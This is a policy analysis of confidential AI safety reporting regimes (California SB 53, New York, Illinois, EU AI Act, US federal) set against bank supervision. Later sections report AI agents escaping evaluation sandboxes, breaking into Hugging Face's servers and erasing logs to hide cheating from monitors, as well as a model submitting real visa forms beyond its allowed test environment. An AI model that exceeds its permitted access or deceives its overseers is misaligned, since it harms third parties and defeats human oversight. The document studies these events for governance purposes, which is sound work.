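# Can Confidential Reporting to Governments Hold Frontier AI Developers Accountable?

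## What accountability requires, and why banks are the comparison

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They now give governments safety information that the public does not see. Laws such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require some of these disclosures, and developers make others under voluntary arrangements. If a developer reports a serious danger this way, and the rules keep everyone outside the government from learning of it, has anyone held the developer to account?

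For more than a century, bank supervisors have learned things about private firms that depositors, investors and journalists never hear, and have tried to correct the firms' behaviour mostly in private. No other industry has as long a record of what confidential oversight does and fails to do.

### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single minister. Scholars of government still use this definition, though people also use the word more loosely, often as a synonym for transparency or good behaviour.

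Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, is necessary. Some think that reporting, explaining and debating are enough. Bovens insists on consequences, because without them the actor is merely handing over information. A forum that never punishes anyone can still hold people to account if they know that it could. The forum also doesn't have to impose the punishment itself. An ombudsman might only expose a failing and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls frontier AI. They argue that a record of who decided what makes a company answerable, but that the company becomes accountable only if its explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction.

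Bovens was writing about public bodies, mainly European ones, so applying his definition to a private company extends it slightly. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, makes that extension on the ground that the definition requires one to specify who answers to whom and what consequences may follow. It also treats the standards for judging conduct as a separate element. This matters here because a bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, but there is no agreed number for how safe an AI model is.

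Under this definition, a developer can be held accountable in secret, provided it must explain itself to an official with the power to question and penalise it. Publishing a document is not enough on its own, because there may be no particular body that reads it and can demand answers.

In *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, a longer version of the same argument, Bovens (2006) reserves the term "public accountability" for account-giving that is in principle open to everyone, which excludes discreet internal informing. The forum's judgement has to be public too. A confidential report can therefore make a developer accountable to the government, but cannot by itself make it accountable to the public.

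Whether that is good enough depends on a second relationship. Bovens describes democratic government as a chain in which voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to civil servants. Each explains its conduct to whoever delegated power to it, so everyone in the middle of the chain is both a forum that hears explanations from below and an actor that owes them to those above. The official who receives a developer's report is in this position. The developer answers to the official, who should in turn answer to the legislature and the public for what he or she did with the report.

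Secrecy may help the relationship between developer and government, if companies are franker when they expect no publicity. It mostly hinders the relationship between government and public, because a legislator cannot easily question an official about a warning whose existence is secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the general point that a supervisor may come to depend on the company it supervises for information and expertise, while outsiders struggle to judge how well the supervisor is doing.

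### How bank supervision works

Regulators write rules that apply to many firms, while supervisors watch individual firms, with access to internal information and wide discretion over how to respond. The two roles are easy to confuse, partly because the same agencies often do both. In the lecture *Clinical supervision*, Woods (2026), the outgoing head of the UK's banking supervisor, calls supervision peculiar in a capitalist economy. Woods considers inspectors, police officers and fire wardens as comparisons but settles on a doctor, who examines the patient, makes a diagnosis, prescribes, and revises the diagnosis as new symptoms appear. The supervisor is also something of a public health official, since a failing bank can infect others.

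*Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo 2026) shows why rules alone are not enough. The first international capital rules treated a bank's promise to lend as riskless if it lasted up to one year, and as carrying some risk if it lasted longer. Banks began making many promises that lasted just under a year, which complied with the rule but exposed them to more risk than its drafters had assumed. The public could not see this; two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported it. Regulators later closed the gap by requiring capital against all committed credit lines. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor, has since heard of banks offering "uncommitted" lines with an informal assurance that they will honour them. Those lines appear in no formal report to regulators, so someone has to be inside the bank to find them.

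Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Their examiners look at how carefully a bank makes its loans, test the models it uses to estimate losses, and talk to its managers. Dedicated teams of examiners watch the largest banks all year. What the examiners find and write is *confidential supervisory information*, which the bank generally may not disclose without permission.

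A bank examination usually ends in a *CAMELS rating*. Examiners score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall score. The rating is secret, but Tarullo explains that a poor one raises the premium a bank pays for deposit insurance and can require it to get approval before changing its directors or senior managers. A bank that wants to share an owner with an investment bank needs an overall rating of 1 or 2.

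When examiners want something fixed, they normally send a *supervisory finding*, a private written demand that the bank correct a weakness. American agencies call it a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. Banks usually comply even though much of this correspondence isn't legally binding, partly because the same agencies can delay a merger or take an *enforcement action*, which is an order or agreement to correct a problem. Informal enforcement actions usually stay secret, but formal ones are legally binding and usually become public, and agencies can back them up with fines or by removing a bank's officers.

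Bank supervisors gained these intermediate powers late. For decades after Congress created the Comptroller's office in the 1860s, its main legal power was to close a bank. That was so drastic that examiners relied on persuasion and the faint threat of closure. Congress added orders to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and fines in 1978. In Britain, supervision itself was informal until 1979, when the Bank of England gained a statutory role after a wave of failures among smaller lenders. Woods notes that as few as six people are said to have worked directly on supervising banks when the failures began.

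### Why banks have supervisors, and which reasons carry over

American states originally examined banks because of banknotes. In the early nineteenth century, private banks issued their own notes, and a note's value depended on the soundness of the bank that issued it. The states that had chartered the banks therefore wanted to know their condition, and New York began periodic checks under an act of 1829. There are more reasons to examine banks today, and some apply to AI developers better than others.

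One is opacity, since a bank's published balance sheet shows how much it has lent on commercial property but not how carefully it chose the borrowers or what the buildings are now worth. Borrowers can also keep up payments on bad loans until a recession arrives. Tarullo adds that no one can directly measure the risk that a bank will fail, which is what regulators care about. An environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney, but banking regulators have to rely on stand-ins such as capital ratios, and supervisors check whether these still reflect the risk. Risk can also build up quickly, because a bank can move money from one line of business to another faster than a factory can change its products.

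All of this applies to frontier developers, arguably with more force. An outsider can try a released model but cannot see how the company trained it, what its internal tests found, or what unreleased models are doing inside the company. The developer may not understand its own system either, a problem banks mostly don't have. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its significance only after an audit in July. An examiner working alongside them in May would have had the same puzzling evidence and no obvious advantage in interpreting it.

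The incident illustrates another reason for supervision, which is that losses fall on people who had no say in the risk. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's experiment. This is the strongest part of the comparison with banks, whose failures also harm outsiders. Woods cites research that puts the average long-run cost of a financial crisis, even a well-managed one, at around 43% of a year's national output, most of it borne by people other than the banks' executives and shareholders. There is no comparable estimate for AI, since the worst outcomes have not happened.

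The argument that governments should supervise banks because depositors don't applies poorly to AI. Ordinary depositors cannot judge a bank's loans, and since the 1930s deposit insurance has given most Americans little reason to try. Banks can therefore take risks with cheap money from people who are not watching, a problem economists call moral hazard. Because the government provides the insurance, it has its own interest in watching the banks. AI users cannot inspect what they rely on either, but no government insures them in this way. Many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not customers, so they cannot withdraw their business as depositors can.

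Woods's own explanation fits AI least well. Deposits are debts of the bank, so the public cannot depend on them without depending on the bank's financial health. The bank and its supervisor therefore both want to keep the bank from failing. An AI developer can be financially healthy and still build something dangerous, and its supervisor might want it to delay the model it most wants to sell. If some of the cooperation in bank supervision comes from a shared interest in the bank's survival, officials who supervise AI developers should expect less cooperation.

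Even so, people inside and outside the industry continue to propose bank supervision as a model. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that when nobody yet knows which rules to write, officials need access to information and the discretion to act on it more than they need a rulebook. Wills concedes that industry may capture its supervisors, that they can use their discretion arbitrarily, and that the secrets they hold will attract hackers. The full paper behind the essay, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision only where it could achieve a goal that no other form of regulation can, and where that goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion.

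Anthropic has also drawn the comparison with banks. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company promised outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the plan but point out that it lacks three things they think make bank supervision work, namely supervisors whom the bank does not pay, a known sequence of escalating measures, and the power to stop an activity as the final measure.

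The claim that supervision turned banks into institutions people trust with their money may be too generous to bank supervision. Tarullo, who knows the system far better than most of those who want to copy it, concludes that it is prone to recurring and serious failures even under leaders who believe in it. A regulator given a bank supervisor's powers could therefore still use them badly.

### Four tests

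Bovens's definition and the banking experience suggest four questions to ask about any confidential reporting regime. The first three are about the developer's relationship with the government, and the last is about the government's relationship with everyone else.

1. *Does the information arrive true and complete?* The company usually writes the report. Amodei said of Anthropic's own published risk documents that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. The same temptation exists when the reader is an official. A report can also be honest and still miss the point, as one from OpenAI's engineers in May 2026 might have done.

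2. *Can officials understand and verify it?* A forum that cannot challenge an account is only an audience for it. Officials need enough expertise to know what to ask, and enough access to check the answer against something the company did not select for them. Wills warns that AI companies can pay far more than governments for the people who have that expertise.

3. *Can they act, and do they?* In the 1920s Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, thought that Barclays and Lloyds were taking dangerous risks by buying banks overseas. Norman had no power to make them sell, and denied the subsidiaries access to the Bank's facilities instead, to little immediate effect. American agencies in 2006 had far more power. When they proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, members of Congress from both parties objected that it would hurt growth. Over 500 banks failed in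 the years that followed, and many had lost heavily on such loans. Tarullo tells the story to show how few people want strict supervision while times are good.

4. *Can anyone outside tell whether they did?* In American banking the answer usually comes after a collapse. Since 1991 an inspector general has had to investigate every bank failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, and the reports on three large failures in 2023 gave the public its first real look at how examiners handle banks of that size. Such reports cannot reveal how many other banks the examiners saved. AI makes the problem harder, because a danger that officials quietly fixed and one that they ignored, and that happened to do no harm, look exactly alike from outside.

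## What developers must tell governments in private

California is the only American state that currently requires frontier developers to send safety reports to a government. It passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025, and the duties began in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules require more detail. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements and guidance, and on an October 2026 White House demand whose legal force is unclear.

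### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the company and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

Much of the law is about what developers must publish. A large developer has to post a framework on its website explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments publicly whenever it releases a new model. Two other kinds of document go privately to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes.

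One is a report of a *critical safety incident*, which means any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

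A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

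So a developer generally has nothing to report until somebody has been hurt, unless its model has deceived it. Earlier drafts of the bill covered more incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final text for lawmakers, lists a recent amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, possibly the police, within 24 hours. The incident report can be very short. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. If the developer learns more, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

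The report requires so little information that an official could receive a punctual and truthful one and still not know what went wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, says that California will still need to make sure the government receives sufficient information about serious incidents. Business groups complained that 15 days was too rigid because a company might not know all the facts by then, but this seems a weaker objection given how little the report requires.

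The other private document is the *internal-use risk summary*. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months unless they give the office another "reasonable schedule" in writing.

The quarterly summary matters because the law requires a public report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. A company could therefore use a powerful new model internally for months to write code and run experiments without publishing anything about it. During that time, the summary may be the only information the law requires the company to give anyone outside it. The company keeps the full assessment, and the law does not prescribe how long or detailed the summary should be. The law does forbid materially false or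 misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but a summary can leave out a great deal without saying anything false.

Until it was amended in September 2025, the bill called for public disclosure of risk assessments of internally used models. The amendments replaced this with confidential summaries for the state. They also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The legislative analysis gives no reason for making the internal assessments private, but trade groups had been pressing for more protection of trade secrets and security information. Even after the change, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals and foreign adversaries would try to steal the summaries.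 Anthropic supported the bill, including the confidential summaries.

California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any new limit on public access to official records. SB 53 justifies keeping the reports private on the grounds that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Act also finds that greater transparency can advance accountability and public trust. Both findings can be true, but the Act does not explain why developers must publish a summary of a released model's risks but can report an unreleased model's risks privately.

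### Who in California can read the reports

Incident reports, internal-use summaries, and reports that employees make under the law's whistleblower provisions are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone ask to see government documents. The rules on sharing within government differ between incident reports and internal-use summaries.

The Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. The clause that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries, which cover the least visible risks. The office must limit access to those summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". The Act gives officials there no explicit way to send an alarming summary to the legislature, or even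 to the attorney general, who alone can sue a developer for breaking the law. As written, the Act makes the summaries harder for elected representatives to see than incident reports, though officials might find another legal basis for sharing them.

Banks need permission to disclose what their examiners find, but under SB 53 a developer can publish its incident report or internal-use summary at any time. The law only prevents outsiders from getting these documents from the state when the company would rather keep them private.

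### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which sets out that version, copies California's definitions of a frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. But developers in New York must send their reports to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The head of the office answers to the same superintendent as the bank examiners.

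The office resembles a bank supervisor in some ways. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, naming its main owners and people officials can contact. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the Act, much as banks pay towards their own supervision. The office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, for example on what a company learns after an incident.

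The RAISE Act, however, has no equivalent of the bank examination, so officials rely on documents the company writes. The department's experience may help it judge those documents, and it may use its rulemaking power to ask for better ones. But its new office starts with much less access to AI developers than the department's bank examiners have to banks.

New York also gives developers less time to report incidents than California does, 72 hours instead of 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm briefing, highlights this as a marked departure. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's can run from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, which makes it harder to put off reporting by continuing to investigate.

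New York also requires internal-use summaries every quarter, but a developer needs the office's agreement to follow a different schedule. The office may share the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. That fixes the gap in California's sharing clause. The documents are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law, even after the office shares them.

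Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again uses California's definitions, with New York's 72-hour deadline and "reasonable belief" standard. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general at the same time. Internal-use summaries go to the emergency agency, under a "specific need to know" rule like California's that covers staff in both offices. The law again explicitly allows incident reports, but not summaries, to be shared with the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

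Illinois kept an audit requirement that California dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's transparency provisions. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company then publishes the auditor's report with redactions and sends the state the redacted copy. If officials ask for access to the report, the law again gives it to them "with redactions". Officials may therefore see no more of the report than the public does, which is odd because the usual argument for confidential reporting is that officials can safely see what the public can't.

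Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as having created a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a broader consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. That looks right for what companies publish, but private reporting is less uniform. A developer that suspects a critical safety incident in January 2027 will have three days to tell New York and Illinois, and 15 days from discovery to tell California. Most companies will probably work to the shortest deadline and send all three states much the same report.

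### The European Union

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The company must then assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

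Serious incidents under the Act include deaths; serious harm to people's health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A model that caused unlawful discrimination could therefore trigger a report in the EU, but it would fall far below the reporting threshold in the three American states.

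The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote and delivered to the Commission in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are mandatory. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, while a company that doesn't sign has to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

The main document that signatories to the Code submit privately is the Model Report, which is due to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the European market, with a short extension available in some cases. The report describes the model and explains how the company identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks. The company must also justify its decision to release the model, including why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. This is much closer to giving an account, in Bovens's sense, than sending a quarterly summary to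 California's government. Signatories may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, and they publish a summarised version only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first report can be incomplete, but the company must update it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The company must also describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. California does not require developers to give officials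 this information.

Everyone who applies the AI Act must protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain, including source code. Officials may request only the data they strictly need and may exchange information with other authorities under the same duty of confidentiality.

The European regime is weak on models that developers keep in-house, which is where California's is strongest. The AI Office gets its fullest account of a model in the Model Report, which is due when the developer is ready to put the model on the market. A developer that keeps its best model in-house may therefore have to send California a quarterly summary of the risk long before it has to send the AI Office a Model Report.

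| | In force | Who receives reports | Deadline for incidents | Regular private risk report | What the public gets from the private reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Summary of internal-use assessments, normally quarterly | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
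| **New York** | January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | As in California, but the office must agree to a different schedule | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| **Illinois** | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Emergency management agency; attorney general also receives incident reports | As in New York | As in New York, sent to the emergency agency | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
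| **European Union** | August 2025 | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Model Report when a model goes on the market | Summarised Model Report, where necessary |
| **US federal government** | Voluntary | Several agencies; reporting system still under construction | "Immediate", according to the White House | None required | No general requirement |

### The federal government

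The oldest federal channel gives officials access to models rather than written reports. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The government could learn more from these agreements than from any of the state forms, because testers can try things that a company's report doesn't mention. But the agreements are voluntary, and having one doesn't by itself oblige a company to report an accident inside its own laboratory.

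In September 2026 the White House added an executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which implies that it can't be enforced in court.

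In May and August, a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a department website and submitted that. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the episode prompted the first "action" of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had just set up.

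Hoefer writes that the task force then told AI companies to report any incident with their models immediately and to repair the damage promptly. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other problems.

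No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. Companies face a demand to report immediately, through a system that Michael has yet to build, with no stated definition of an incident and no stated penalty. They may well comply anyway, because a company that hopes to sell to the government or avoid stricter rules has good reasons to keep the White House happy. But that pressure works only as long as the White House cares about reporting, and it gives developers little help in deciding what counts as an incident.

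The day after the meeting, a much more careful definition came from NIST, the federal standards agency; the NSA, which gathers signals intelligence and protects government systems; and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It uses the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, for what most people still call advanced AI.

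Under its definition, an *SI control incident* happens when an agent does something significant and uninstructed that undermines the rules or safeguards keeping it within its task and under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action, so an agent that follows a hacker's hidden instructions falls under ordinary cybersecurity. An *SI control near-miss* is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

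An event can meet either definition even if nobody is hurt and no outsider notices. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts a stranger without permission could qualify, and Hoefer argues that the visa applications could too. The definitions thus cover much more than the state laws do, and under them companies are expected to learn from events that caused no damage.

According to Hoefer, companies following the practices would also produce better evidence by keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agent did, finding the root cause and writing a report afterwards. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The document also creates channels for telling the three agencies about incidents and near-misses.

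The broadest duty is the only one a company can ignore. Each developer has to set its own criteria for the severity of events because the agencies leave common severity scores to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, still lists sharing incident information and clarifying responsibilities among the remaining tasks.

State law could give federal standards some force. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, and breaking it becomes a violation of state law, even if the document is voluntary at the federal level. It isn't obvious that the October document would qualify. California might also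 receive less information this way, because the federal document doesn't have to require any report to the state. New York addressed this problem by requiring developers who take this route to send it a copy of every report they send to Washington.

### The Mythos briefings

Some of the most consequential private disclosures of 2026 followed none of these procedures. Early in the year, Anthropic found that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover software security flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human team. The model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly and instead created a programme, Project Glasswing, to give a small group of companies access so they could repair their software.

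Ovais Rehman Shah describes what happened next in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on the regulation blog Notice & Comment. Anthropic had been consulting CISA and had privately briefed senior federal officials on what the model could do. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo to the Treasury and warned them in private. JPMorgan's chief executive was invited but couldn't attend.

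This seems to have worked quite well as a way of getting an urgent warning to the right people. A developer found a danger and told the government before making the model generally available, and the officials responsible for banks soon warned them. None of the three state laws would have produced an incident report, because discovering that a model is dangerous is not an incident under any of them.

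Nobody can check what happened at the meeting. Shah writes that it produced "no rules, no written record, and no public statement". Outsiders can't be sure whether anyone took notes, but neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve released an account, and both declined to answer journalists. Congress would have trouble establishing whether the officials understood the warning, passed it on accurately, or should have called in hospitals and power companies as well.

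Shah's own concern is with the banks. If one later suffers a cyberattack, its directors may have to show in court what the government told them and why their response was reasonable, without any document to rely on. The article proposes that the Treasury, the bank supervisors and CISA agree on when to hold such meetings and who must attend, and that they send attendees a written summary afterwards. The summary would not have to be published, because the privilege that protects bank examinations could also cover it. Agencies might object that written records limit their discretion and can end up in lawsuits. Shah answers that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own accounts of what the meeting meant, which the agencies can neither see nor correct.

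That would be an improvement, but it covers only the second half of the exchange. No one would yet be required to record the conversations in which Anthropic told federal officials what its model could do and the officials could have questioned its decisions.

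## What never reaches the government

Before a developer sends a government one of these reports, it has to notice the event, decide that the law covers it, and file in time. If any of these steps doesn't happen, officials receive nothing, and they can't tell whether the company had no incidents, overlooked one, or decided that the law didn't cover it. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI agents that misbehave, uses the criminology term "dark figure" for events that never enter the record.

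The best test so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI later published a detailed chronology. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when agents running on those models attacked Hugging Face to look for the evaluation's answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

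### What OpenAI noticed, and when

These dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Axios highlights the alert of 27 June.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to OpenAI's agents and decide that the evaluation need not stop |
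| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
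| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

OpenAI warned Hugging Face nine days after the first break-in, and for almost all of that time it didn't know it had anything to warn about. If an official had asked on 17 July whether OpenAI's models had attacked another company, its security team could truthfully have said that it knew of no such attack.

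Hugging Face did better, stopping the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It also told law enforcement, but could only describe an unknown outside attacker. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that many experts assumed a foreign government was responsible. Some part of the government therefore probably heard about the attack before OpenAI knew of its own role, but did not hear that an OpenAI model had carried it out, which is what made it an AI safety incident.

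OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. The leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance of what another team had seen in May. The company also wasn't running its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it now uses would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

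Other incidents suggest that late discovery is common. *Deviant Machines* notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases. It adds that a dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* describes a review at Anthropic that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other companies. Members of Congress asked whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic in Anthropic's test environments before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was supposed to read the logs. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar says Anthropic's first reply did not address the question.

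A reporting deadline doesn't help when a developer fails to notice an incident, because the deadline starts running only once the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that the incident has happened. A company that reads its logs carelessly therefore gets more time than one that reads them well, and may never have to report at all. Bank supervisors depend less on what a bank notices, because their examiners can read the loan files themselves.

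### Whether the law covered it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law was not meant to require a report every time an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident.

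Two legal researchers had already worked through the definition in July and reached a similar but more hesitant conclusion. As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out, three of the law's four categories require actual harm:

- *Access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft.* This counts only if death or bodily injury results. The incident injured nobody.
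- *A catastrophic risk that materialises.* The law does have autonomous cyberattacks in mind here, but only on the scale of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The harm to Hugging Face was nowhere near that.
- *Loss of control.* OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the everyday sense of the words. The law again asks for death or bodily injury.

The remaining category is deception, which requires no injury. An event qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

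In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. By late August, OpenAI had reported that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs so that the evaluator wouldn't realise they had cheated, and that they were quite explicit about this in their reasoning. That looks like deception of the developer. Hiding the evidence helps the agents get a better score and also subverts OpenAI's monitoring, though a lawyer could still argue that they only wanted the score.

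The law's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes it more broadly, as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't planned an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exception.

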